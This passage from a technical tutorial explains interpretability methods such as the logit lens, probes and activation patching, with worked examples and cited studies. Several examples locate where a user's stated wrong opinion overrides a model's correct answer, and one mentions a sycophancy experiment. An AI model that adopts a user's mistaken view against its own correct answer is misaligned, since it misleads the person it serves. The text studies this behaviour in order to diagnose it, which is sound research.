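The logit lens can also seem to show an override when the wrong answer led all along and the last layers only widened its lead. Suppose the correct answer trails by 0.2 logits at layer 20, by 0.5 at layer 25 and by 4 at the end. Its share of the two answers' combined probability falls from 45% to 38% to 2%, with most of the drop coming after layer 25.

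Checking each prompt for a change of sign rules this case out. Comparing these prompts with questions that the model answers correctly shows what the last layers are doing. If the correct answer's lead also grows from about 0.5 to 4 in those layers, they strengthen whichever answer is ahead, whether or not it is correct.

Correctly answered questions also help in judging a lens that shows nothing. If the lens output at layer 12 does not distinguish yes-questions from no-questions even when the model gets them right, then not seeing the correct answer there in the wrong runs is no evidence that it is absent. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), which traces how models act on the user's expertise, applies a similar rule to its patching results. It discards the 20.1% of measurements where its readout cannot separate the two conditions to begin with. Lens studies could leave out layers on the same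 grounds.

### Lens against probe

Researchers disagree about whether a lens or a trained probe gives better evidence of what a model has computed. Halawi and colleagues prefer the lens, which uses the model's own unembedding, and the arithmetic of the residual stream partly supports them. If the middle state favours the correct answer along the unembedding's directions, that advantage counts towards the final logit difference unless later layers cancel it. The direction a probe finds is not guaranteed to affect the output in this way.

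*Understanding AI from the Inside* nevertheless classes the logit lens as correlational, because the lens shows which tokens can be recovered from a state but does not test what role they play in the computation. That is right, even though the state's contribution to the final sum is real. The contribution may favor the same tokens on every prompt and always be cancelled by later layers. Nor does it show that any later component reads the state and uses what is there.

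The argument for probes is that the logit lens misses too much. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan studied multi-digit addition in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. Probes could decode the digits of the result almost perfectly in the deeper layers, but the lens reliably ranked the correct next token first only near the output. A researcher using only the lens would have concluded that the model computed the sum later than the probes suggest.

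A successful probe may still detect information that the model does not use. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of written reasoning, tried to distinguish examples in which an error in the reasoning carried through to the answer from examples in which it did not. The logit lens curves for faithful and unfaithful reasoning looked the same, with a mean gap of 0.017 logits at the second-to-last layer, so the researchers turned to probes. But adding a probe's direction to the residual stream at layer 21, at a range of strengths, changed the error rate no more than adding a random direction did. Perhaps the model does not use the information the probe detected, or perhaps it uses that information in a form that a single direction does not capture.

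Amnesic probing, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes, removes a direction instead of adding one. If $w$ is the probe's direction, the researcher replaces the state $h$ with

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

so that the state has no component left along $w$, and runs the remaining layers. If performance on the task drops, the removed information contributed to it. If nothing changes, the model may still have used the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere. The removal can also damage other concepts that share the direction, which would make a drop misleading.

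*Lagged Coupling* (2026) separately measures how well a probe can read an answer, how well the model's own output scores reflect it, and how much adding the probe's direction changes the output. It reports that internal representations become readable before they causally affect the output. A high probe score alongside a flat lens curve is therefore ambiguous. The model may have a readout failure, later layers may still have to convert the answer into the unembedding's directions, or the probe may have picked up a correlate, such as the question's difficulty, that no later layer uses.

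Even when a lens reading responds to an intervention, the size of the change can overstate the effect on the model's answer. In an experiment with the Jacobian lens, *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) replaced the output of one attention block, at layer 39, with the block's output from a prompt involving a different language. The lens reading moved clearly towards that language, but the model switched to the answer the new language implied in only 1 of 80 pairs. Replacing the whole residual stream at the same layer produced that answer in 29 pairs. Replacing only the attention output still shifted the margin between the answers, about a seventh as far as replacing the whole stream did.

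### An answer that takes effect before the lens shows it

Swapping internal states can also show the layer at which an answer begins to determine the output. Joshua Batson, who co-wrote the Jacobian lens paper, described such a test in 2026 on multiplication in Qwen 2.5 7B, which writes a product such as 168 one digit at a time. At the positions where the model predicts the digits, Batson replaced the residual stream with states from either a single problem with a different product or an average over many such problems. When he swapped states at layer 20, the model very rarely gave the swapped-in answer. The probability of that answer rose for swaps at layers 22 to 24 and reached its maximum by layer 24, where the logit lens readout had barely begun to change.

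In this case, the state at the answer position determined the digit before the lens showed it. A correct answer could in principle take the lead and lose it within such a gap without appearing on a lens curve. The lag can also make an override appear later than it happened, because a curve may turn at the layer where the model converts a result into the unembedding's directions, some layers after computing it.

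The lens showed the output digit later than the swap's causal effect appeared, but a linear probe on the same model detected it earlier. At layer 20, where the swap still had little effect, the probe identified the digit 50.8% of the time and had it among its top three guesses in 90% of cases. It was about as confident at layer 5, where the model is unlikely to have done much of the multiplication.

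These results come from an informal online exchange about one model and one kind of problem. The weak effect at layer 20 also does not prove that the digit was missing there, since later layers could attend to the original numbers in the prompt and recompute their product.

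## How does activation patching find the layers and components behind an answer?

Batson's swaps in the multiplication problems are an example of activation patching. The standard procedure needs two prompts.

1. Choose a clean and a corrupted prompt that differ as little as possible but lead to different answers.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its internal states.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the logits of the two answers.
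4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one internal state with the stored state from the clean run. Let the later layers compute as usual.
5. Measure how far the logits have moved towards those of the clean run.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every layer, position or component of interest, and average over many pairs of prompts.

In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". Copying in a single state, from layer 20 at the token "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, changes the answer to "Paris". The logit lens ranks "France" first in that state and "Paris" only third.

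In this example the corrupted run makes no mistake, since the Colosseum is in Rome. The experiment finds where the model keeps the information about the landmark. To find where the model loses a correct answer, the researcher keeps the question the same and corrupts the prompt by adding something that leads the model to a wrong answer, such as a user's wrong opinion.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) traces the method to causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Vig and colleagues used it to study gender bias in language models in 2020. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a variant that needs only one written prompt. They added random noise to the embeddings of the prompt's subject, then restored states from the clean run to see which ones recovered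 the correct fact.

### Choosing the two prompts

Swapping a state that is the same in both runs changes nothing, so the choice of prompts determines what patching can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the Colosseum prompt. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the states that carry the landmark. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds the states that carry the language, but it may miss those that recall the fact, because both prompts could use the same components to recall it.

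In multiple-choice questions, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) swaps either the symbol of the correct option or its content. Swapping the symbol traces which letter the model is going to give, while swapping the content traces which answer it has chosen. Similarly, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* corrupts the prompt "The number of a's in apple is" by changing the word, the letter, or both, so that a different part of the prompt is responsible for the new count each time. Changing "apple" to "ada" raises the correct count from 1 to 2, changing "a" to "p" also raises it to 2, and making both changes lowers it to 0.

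Patching position by position also requires the two prompts to have the same number of tokens. Adding "I believe the answer is (B)" makes one prompt longer, so the researcher can either add a neutral sentence of equal length to the clean prompt or patch only the answer position, which both prompts have. *Semantic Gravity Wells* patches only the answer position when it compares prompts with and without the instruction to avoid a word.

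### Recovery, and a late head worked through

Researchers usually express the effect of a patch as recovery, the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

$LD$ is the logit difference, and all three runs use the same correct and wrong tokens. A recovery of 0% means that the patch did not change the logit difference, and 100% means that it restored the clean run's logit difference. Recovery can fall below 0% if the patch pushes the model further towards the wrong answer, or exceed 100% if it makes the model favour the correct answer more strongly than the clean run did.

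The two-coordinate model used earlier to explain normalisation also shows how this works for a late override. Ignoring normalisation, the first coordinate is the correct token's logit and the second is the wrong token's. At a middle layer, the residual stream at the answer position is (3, 1) in both runs. In the corrupted run, a late head then reads the user's opinion from an earlier token and adds (0, 4), while in the clean run it adds nothing.

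| Patch into the corrupted run | Final state | Logit difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 5) | −2 | 0% |
| Middle state, (3, 1) | (3, 5) | −2 | 0% |
| Late head's output, (0, 0) | (3, 1) | +2 | 100% |
| Residual stream after the head's layer, (3, 1) | (3, 1) | +2 | 100% |

Patching the middle state has no effect, because it replaces (3, 1) with an identical vector and the head still adds (0, 4) afterwards. Patching the whole residual stream at the answer position, one layer at a time, therefore gives 0% at every layer before the head's and 100% from that layer on. The jump identifies the layer, and patching the outputs within that layer identifies the head. The logit lens results are consistent with this here, since they show the correct answer ahead by 2 in both runs until the head acts.

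Patching each layer at the opinion's position gives the opposite pattern. If the clean prompt has a neutral word there, replacing the stream at that position before the head's layer recovers 100%, because the head no longer reads an opinion. Replacing it from the head's layer onward recovers nothing, because the head has already read the opinion. On a grid of layers and positions, the high recovery moves from the opinion's position to the answer position at the head's layer.

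Now suppose two late heads each add (0, 4). The final state is (3, 9) and the logit difference is −6. Patching either head alone raises the difference to −2, a recovery of 50%, but the model still answers incorrectly. A measure that only counts changed answers would score both heads zero. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures when searching for components.

They also warn that a patch can raise the logit difference just by damaging the model. In the original example, a patch that destroyed all information about both answers and left their logits equal would raise the difference from −2 to 0, which counts as a 50% recovery. Plotting the two logits separately shows whether the patch raised the correct answer's logit or only lowered the wrong one's.

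Recovery is also unreliable when the two runs barely differ. If the logit difference falls only from 1.2 to 1.0, a patch that raises it by 0.3 has a recovery of 150%. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) avoids this by keeping only prompts with a logit difference above 1 or below −1. The paired prompts have opposite answers, so their logit differences are always more than 2 apart.

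### Patching in both directions

Putting clean states into the corrupted run is called denoising. The reverse, noising, puts corrupted states into the clean run and shows which ones break the correct answer. In the example with one late head, inserting the head's corrupted output of (0, 4) into the clean run changes the logit difference from +2 to −2, so both methods identify the same head.

Denoising and noising can give different results when components work together. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a component that needs correct input from two earlier components. Restoring only one of the two in the corrupted run (denoising) does nothing, because the other is still corrupted. Corrupting either one in the clean run (noising) breaks the answer. If one correct input is enough, denoising finds both components and noising finds neither.

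A user's opinion could influence the answer through two heads, either of which can override the correct answer alone. The model then answers correctly only if both heads have their clean activations. Denoising one head at a time would not restore the correct answer, so a researcher might conclude that neither head matters. Noising one head at a time would identify both, because corrupting either is enough to change the answer.

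When both prompts have a clear answer, researchers can patch in both directions by swapping the prompts' roles. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does this with 160 pairs of prompts, one leading Qwen3-4B-Instruct to a short-term choice and the other to a long-term one. Restoring the short-term choice in the long-term run is the same experiment as disrupting the long-term choice. The researchers still patched in both directions because the model might compute the two choices differently.

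### From whole states to single heads

How much a patch carries over depends on what is replaced. Replacing the residual stream at one position brings in the combined effect of all earlier layers, while replacing the output of an attention block, an MLP or a single head brings in only what that component added. But that output still depends on the component's input, so patching it can restore an answer that an earlier component made possible.

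Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching the residual stream first, then patching smaller units where that has an effect. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* patches the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs at all positions in all 36 layers. Finer patches can replace one neuron, or only the part of a state that lies along a chosen direction.

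Some researchers instead patch several adjacent layers together, as Meng and colleagues did. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, comparing this method with patching the same MLP layers one at a time and adding up the effects. The highest effect from joint patching was 1.40 times the highest summed effect for windows of 3 layers, 1.75 times for 5 and 1.59 times for 10. The single-layer effects had only a weak peak. A sharp peak from joint patching may therefore reflect the combined effect of several layers, and does not show that the layer at its centre holds the answer.

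### Following a path between components

An ordinary patch affects every later component that reads the changed state. In path patching, the researcher replaces component A's output only in the input to component B.

Suppose an earlier head copies the opinion to the answer position, into a third coordinate that the unembedding does not read. The late head reads that coordinate and adds 4 to the wrong answer's coordinate. Patching either head's output then recovers 100%, so ordinary patching doesn't show how their roles differ. Patching the path from the earlier head to the late one also recovers 100%, but patching its direct path to the unembedding recovers nothing, so the earlier head affects the answer only through the late one.

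In this version, when the whole residual stream is patched one layer at a time, the effect jumps at the earlier head's layer, because from then on the stream at the answer position carries the opinion. The logit lens still shows the correct answer ahead until the late head acts, so patching takes effect at an earlier layer than the one where the lens curve turns, as in Batson's experiment.

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) separates these effects with a simpler technique. Just before the corrupted run's final normalisation, the researchers subtract a component's output and add its output from the clean run. The resulting change in the logits is the component's direct effect. They subtract this direct effect from the effect of an ordinary patch to get the indirect effect, which passes through later layers. The earlier head in the example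 has a direct effect of zero.

### Estimating patches from gradients

Patching every component can take too many runs. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 102,400 runs for a single pair of prompts. Each of the 507,904 pairs of heads in different layers could also be a path.

Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once. If $h$ is the state to replace, the effect of a small change in it is roughly the gradient of the logit difference times the change:

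$$LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}} \approx \frac{\partial LD}{\partial h} \cdot (h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}}),$$

with the gradient taken in the corrupted run. The version for paths, edge attribution patching, needs two forward passes and one backward pass to score every path, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Automatic circuit discovery, an earlier method that removes unimportant paths one after another, needs a separate run for each path it tests.

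The estimate is exact only when the logit difference is a linear function of the state, as it is in the example without normalisation. There, the gradient with respect to the late head's output is (1, −1) and the patch changes that output by (0, −4), so the estimated effect is +4, which is correct. With RMS normalisation, the logit difference is −0.49 in the corrupted run and +0.89 in the clean run, a gap of 1.38. The gradient at the corrupted state (3, 5) predicts a change of only 0.68, so the estimated recovery is 50%, although the real patch still recovers 100%.

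The error occurs because removing the head's output also shrinks the vector, and the gradient at the starting point does not reflect how much this raises the scores. In a real model, attention and the MLPs add more nonlinear steps. Gradient estimates are therefore better for choosing candidates, which the researcher can then check with actual patches.

### How the corruption and the metric change the result

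Zhang and Nanda tested whether the details of activation patching affect its results. They compared two ways to corrupt a prompt. One adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of its key tokens, and the other replaces those tokens with similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower".

On 145 pairs of factual prompts, noise produced a clear peak in GPT-2 XL's MLPs around layer 16, in line with Meng and colleagues' results. The peak nearly vanished when tokens were replaced instead. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replaced tokens. In addition and subtraction problems with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, however, replacing the numbers gave a stronger peak than noise did.

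One task helps explain why the two methods disagree, because earlier research had already worked out what individual heads in GPT-2 small do in it. The model has to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Heads known as Name Movers attend to the correct name and copy it. On clean prompts, they gave it an average attention of 0.58. With noise added to the second "John", they split their attention between the names, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" kept the heads' usual pattern but reversed the names' roles.

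Restoring the heads that guide the Name Movers recovered 104% of the logit difference when the prompt was corrupted by replacing tokens, but only 49% when it was corrupted by adding noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that did not occur in training, though they describe their evidence as tentative. They recommend replacing tokens wherever possible.

GPT-2 small also has two Negative Name Movers, heads that lower the correct name's logit. Restoring their clean output in the corrupted run should reduce recovery. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. The table shows how many of the two negative heads they detected with each metric.

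| Corrupted tokens | Corruption | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | Replacement | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Second "John" | Noise | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| First "John" and "Mary" | Replacement | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| First "John" and "Mary" | Noise | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Probability misses these heads because it cannot fall below zero. With the second "John" replaced, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than that. One of the two heads was missed because it lowered the probability by 0.022, less than the detection threshold of 0.027. When the researchers replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the original answer's probability was only 0.0005 before patching. They then found neither head using probability, but still found both using the logit difference.

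The same problem affects studies of overwritten answers. If a user's opinion makes the model confidently wrong, the correct answer may have almost no probability left in the corrupted run, and components that push it down further would go unnoticed. KL divergence can also miss such components, although Zhang and Nanda consider it a reasonable choice. Using it, they found both negative heads when they corrupted the second "John" but neither when they corrupted the other two names.

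The logit difference was the only metric that detected both heads in every case, but it too measures only differences between the runs. If a head subtracts 1 from the correct answer's logit in both runs, swapping its outputs changes nothing, and its recovery is zero. The choice of prompts also affects which helpful heads are detected. The logit difference detected one of the three Name Movers when the second "John" was replaced, and all three when the other two names were replaced.

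### Does a patched state still resemble a natural one?

Patching is informative only if the model processes the patched state much as it would a natural one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this can fail when a patch replaces only part of a vector. Suppose that all natural states lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). Replacing the second coordinate of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is not a natural state because it lies 1.41 from the origin.

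In real models, three methods that add or reconstruct parts of a state moved states away from the natural distribution. This shift can be harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. It becomes misleading if the unusual state activates a normally inactive pathway that happens to give the expected answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) had already described such an illusion for patches along a single direction.

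Patching a whole residual state avoids part of the problem because the inserted vector comes from a real run. But the states at the other positions still come from a different prompt, so the model may never produce that combination in a normal run.

Liu and Chen tested how often such pathways mislead researchers by planting some in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The planted units were inactive on every test prompt, so they did not affect the models' normal answers. After a successful patch, Liu and Chen switched the units off to see whether the patch had depended on them. They also tested a method that searches for the most effective direction to patch. For the three kinds of planted pathway that pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of this method's successes on a pronoun task relied mainly on the planted pathways.

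In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons operating outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share reached about 30% in one test, which searched for directions at the final token other than the one the model was known to use. These figures may be too low, because the detector often misses cases where each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual. They also combine whole-state patches with several riskier kinds, so they do not give an error rate for the ordinary sweep.

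### Controls for a patching experiment

Simple coding errors can also produce convincing results. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports one in its test of StableLM-2, where a layer-numbering mismatch inserted nearly final states at every layer. Recovery was above 100% and about equal throughout the network. The researchers excluded the model from their conclusions.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* checks that a run with no patch reproduces the original probability exactly. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) study prompts with typing errors and similar noise, and measure the share of failed examples that a patch repairs. They set a ceiling for this share by replacing the states at all layers with clean ones, which should restore the correct answer, and a floor by inserting random states.

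Only two of their five main models, Phi-3.5 (100%) and Llama-3-8B (90%), passed the required ceiling of 80%. Qwen2.5-7B reached 67%, Gemma-2-9B 60% and Mistral at most 65%, so the researchers treated those three models' results as exploratory. One possible cause of the low scores is that typing errors change how the text splits into tokens, so clean states end up at the wrong positions.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, passed with 85%, but random states also repaired 20.5% of its failures. Patching clean states into the last third of its layers repaired 42.3%, about twice as many. Without the random-state floor, all 42.3% would have seemed due to the clean states.

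*Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of audio-language models, uses a different control. It patches the answer position at layer 1 and finds almost no effect, while patching at a late layer has a clear effect. This is a weaker test than inserting random states. At layer 1, the answer position holds little more than its own token, so the patch hardly changes anything if that token is the same in both prompts.

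The same study also replaced the states at every position of the late layer, which sometimes shifted the output in the opposite direction from the answer-position patch. This suggests that the positions did not match or that the patch left something out. If the positions match and the patch covers the whole residual stream, the later layers receive exactly what they received in the clean run and must give the same output. The researchers, however, consider the opposite shift unsurprising with so many states replaced.

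## What does a successful or failed patch prove about an override?

A patch that restores the correct answer doesn't show by itself that the model computed that answer and then overwrote it, because some patches succeed whatever caused the error. For example, after the last layer, only the residual stream at the answer position affects the next token. Replacing it with the clean run's state gives exactly the clean run's logits, so recovery is always 100%.

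### Why a last-layer patch locates nothing

If both prompts end in the same token, patching the answer position before the first layer has no effect, and patching it after the last layer fully reproduces the other prompt's output. Recovery from whole-state patches therefore always starts at 0% and ends at 100%, and only the layers where it rises are informative. This matters for the sycophancy experiment discussed later, which patches the last layer.

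In the two-coordinate example, patching an earlier state can distinguish an override from a correct answer that never formed. When a late head overrides a correct answer, the middle state is (3, 1) in both the clean and corrupted runs, so patching it recovers 0%. If the prompt had instead kept the answer from forming, the middle state might be (3, 1) in the clean run and (1, 3) in the corrupted one, with later layers adding nothing. Patching the middle state would then recover 100%. Patching the last layer recovers 100% in both cases.

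High recovery is harder to interpret at a layer where the lens still shows the correct answer ahead. The state that the patch replaced may have lacked the correct answer in some form the lens misses. Or it may have carried the user's opinion, as in the path-patching example, and the patch then removed the trigger for a real override.

Patching a smaller unit, such as one attention head's output, isn't guaranteed to restore the correct answer, even in the last layer, because that output is only part of the final sum. If the patch does restore the answer, the difference between the runs may still have begun before that head, because the head's output in the clean run also depends on the layers before it, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out.

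### Importing an answer or removing an override

The clean run produces the correct answer, so its states may contain that answer. Copying one of them into the corrupted run can therefore add an answer that the corrupted run never contained.

Two hypothetical heads, one overriding the correct answer and one supplying it, each add to a residual stream whose three coordinates are the logits of the correct answer, the wrong answer and a third option. Before the overriding head acts, the stream is (3, 1, 0) in both the clean and corrupted runs. The head adds (0, 4, 0) in the corrupted run and nothing in the clean one. Before the supplying head acts, the stream is (1, 3, 0) in both runs. This head adds (4, 0, 0) in the clean run but nothing in the corrupted run, where the user's opinion diverts its attention.

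| Change to the corrupted run | Overriding head | Supplying head |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 5, 0): wrong answer | (1, 3, 0): wrong answer |
| Insert the head's clean output | (3, 1, 0): correct answer | (5, 3, 0): correct answer |
| Set the head's output to zero | (3, 1, 0): correct answer | (1, 3, 0): wrong answer |
| Insert its output from a clean question whose answer is the third option | (3, 1, 0): correct answer | (1, 3, 4): third option |

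Inserting the clean output recovers 100% for both heads, although only one overrides anything. Looking at each answer's logit separately gives a first hint of which one, because the patch lowers the wrong answer's logit in one case and raises the correct answer's in the other.

Setting the head's output to zero, known as zero ablation, is a stronger test because it brings in nothing from the clean run. If the correct answer returns, the rest of the corrupted run must have been enough to produce it. But zero may be an unnatural output for the head. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, describes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation, which inserts the head's average output instead, slightly more principled. The average should come from prompts with a mix of correct answers, because if they all had the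 answer (D), the average could import (D).

A failed ablation is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a second head may also override the answer, or later components may change their output to make up for the ablated head (self-repair).

The last row of the table uses a donor prompt with a different correct answer. For the helium question, where (D) is correct and the user suggests (B), a suitable donor would be another question that includes no user opinion and has (A) as its answer. If the patched model picks (A), the patch carried over the donor's answer. If it picks (D), the patch removed something that was suppressing (D). If the donor's answer were also (D), both effects would produce (D), and the experimenter couldn't tell them apart. The experimenter should also report how often each letter appears, because a model damaged by the patch may still pick (D) about a quarter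 of the time by chance.

Batson's multiplication experiment used donors of this kind. Counting how often the model gave the swapped-in answer was the right way to find when a state begins to determine the output. But that count measures whether the patch brought in the donor's answer, so it can't show whether the model overrode anything.

### Sufficient or necessary, and for what

Heimersheim and Nanda say that denoising, which puts clean states into the corrupted run, tests whether those states are sufficient to restore the clean behaviour. Noising, which puts corrupted states into the clean run, tests whether the clean states are necessary to maintain that behaviour, and neither result implies the other.

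In a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by promoting "Prize". When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back "Prize". But noising, which patches corrupted activations into the clean run, shows that the head and both embeddings are necessary too.

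For an override, the behaviour to explain is the error in the corrupted run, so "necessary" and "sufficient" are reversed compared with explaining the correct answer. If inserting the late head's clean output into the corrupted run restores the correct answer, the head's corrupted output was necessary for the error. If inserting its corrupted output into the clean run produces the error, that output is sufficient for it. When either of two heads can override the answer alone, each is sufficient for the error and neither is necessary. A claim that a head is sufficient therefore needs to specify whether it is sufficient for the right answer or the wrong one.

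Both claims also apply only to the prompts tested. A head that is necessary for the error when a user writes "I believe the answer is (B)" may have no effect on it when the user cites a textbook.

### Recoveries above 100% and recoveries that don't add up

A recovery above 100% can be genuine. For example, a corrupted run might have a logit difference of −2. In the clean run, one head adds 5 to that difference and another subtracts 1, which gives +2. Patching only the helpful head raises the difference from −2 to +3, a recovery of 125%. Patching only the harmful head lowers it from −2 to −3, a recovery of −25%. Patching both gives 100%.

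A high total recovery is hard to judge. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a proposed circuit can seem to recover all of the model's performance when it contains only half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones. In a search for an override, the harmful components it leaves out may be the ones that overwrite the correct answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. KL divergence penalises deviations in both directions, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the question.

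In that example, the recoveries from patching each head separately add up to the recovery from patching both, but often they don't. In the path-patching example, patching either head alone recovers 100%, and so does patching both. In the Nobel example, restoring only the head's output or only the embedding of "Peace" does nothing, while restoring both brings back the answer.

Normalisation alone can stop the recoveries from individual patches adding up to the recovery from patching all the heads together, even when the heads work independently. In the earlier example, two late heads each add (0, 4) to a stream of (3, 1). Without normalisation, patching either head recovers 50%. With RMS normalisation, the logit difference is −0.89 in the corrupted run, −0.49 with one head patched and +0.89 with both patched. Patching either head alone therefore recovers 23%, while patching both recovers 100%.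 So a recovery of 23% doesn't mean that a head is responsible for 23% of the error.

Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons why patching several layers together had a larger effect than the sum of the single-layer effects. Joint patching may block corrupted information that would otherwise flow between the patched layers, or the layers may perform one computation together.

### The dispute over patching a single direction

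Some researchers replace only the part of a state that lies along one direction $v$ of length 1:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h)\,v.$$

Patching only a subspace of a component's activations could isolate an overriding signal when the component also does other things. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can succeed through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

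Their example is a network that copies a number $x$. Its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit changes with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Patching the third unit from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5, as expected. But patching along the direction that combines the first two units, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again 5. This happens because the difference in the first unit between the two inputs makes the second unit nonzero when patched along this direction.

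They report a similar effect in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about John and Mary. To look for a direction that carries the order of the two names, they used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. The table gives the share of the original logit difference that a patch removes. At 100% the two names are tied on average, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

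| What the patch replaces, at the last token | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in that residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

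For the MLP, the disconnected part consists of activations that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. Most of the patch's effect depends on that part, and replacing the entire MLP activation slightly helps the model. Makelov and his co-authors conclude that the MLP doesn't normally carry the order of the names. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the MLP had learned to represent that order. The residual-stream direction passes the same test.

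Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the test to the copying network's third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Part of that unit's direction is also disconnected from the output, because a change in the second unit can cancel a change in the third. Removing that part lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8, leaving only 20% of the patch's effect. By this standard, the direction that carries the signal would be an illusion too.

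The 20% comes from leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length of 0.45. If the vector is rescaled to length 1, the patch gives the full output of 5, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss even larger. Rescaling doesn't fix the test, because the combined direction also gives 5 with rescaling and keeps 40% of its effect without it. In the copying network, the test can't identify the direction that carries the signal.

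They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. They see a direction that flips 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% of these sentences right, as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and his co-authors had argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that removes nearly half of the logit difference is important even if it rarely flips the answer alone.

The two sides mostly disagree about what the MLP contains. It might hold two signals that normally cancel, and patching one direction would then separate them. Makelov and his co-authors admit this is possible but think it unlikely, because such directions should exist in nearly every MLP between two communicating components. The disagreement matters less for locating an override. If swapping a component's full activation has no effect, the component made no net difference between the two runs, whether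 it contained cancelling signals or nothing relevant. If patching one direction in it then restores the correct answer, that shows how the model could be corrected, but not where the answer was lost.

### A null result in LLaMA-2 and Mistral

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* reports a strong logit lens result and a failed patch. It uses 300 questions written for the study, on financial compliance, medicine and transport, with either a correct or an incorrect answer token appended to each. When the incorrect token was appended, the logit lens at that position showed the correct token's share of the two tokens' combined probability falling to 8% in both models, about 85% of the way through the layers in LLaMA-2 13B and about 91% in Mistral 7B.

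The next step was to replace the residual stream entering one layer of the incorrect run with the state from the correct run. In LLaMA-2 13B, the mean recovery was −1% in the middle layers and −5% in the late ones. In Mistral 7B, the corresponding means were 21% and 16%, and no group of layers stood out.

The study concludes that these results are inconsistent with the simplest account, in which a single layer is responsible. It leaves open whether the preference is spread over many layers or comes from a localised mechanism that the patches missed. Despite its title, the study doesn't claim that the models reject wrong answers, since they may simply conform to the token they were given. Appending an unrelated token could distinguish these two explanations, but this control has not yet been run.

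Even the conclusion about single layers is doubtful. According to the method section, the two runs differ only in their last token. Since each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, all positions before the last have identical states in both runs. Copying the full state at the last position at any layer, including the first, should therefore turn the incorrect run into the correct one. Recovery should be 100% whether the mechanism is localised or distributed.

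A recovery near zero suggests that the patch is faulty or that the prompts don't match their description. The study's sample answers are in fact whole sentences, such as a recommendation of treasury bonds with a reason, so a patch at the last token would leave many other differences in place.

The same argument applies to StableLM-2, which the study excluded partly because its recovery was high from the first layer on. A correct patch should give high recovery from the first layer in this design, although the 138% recovery on one type of question still points to an error. The study also states that recovery can't legitimately exceed 100%, which isn't true of patches in general.

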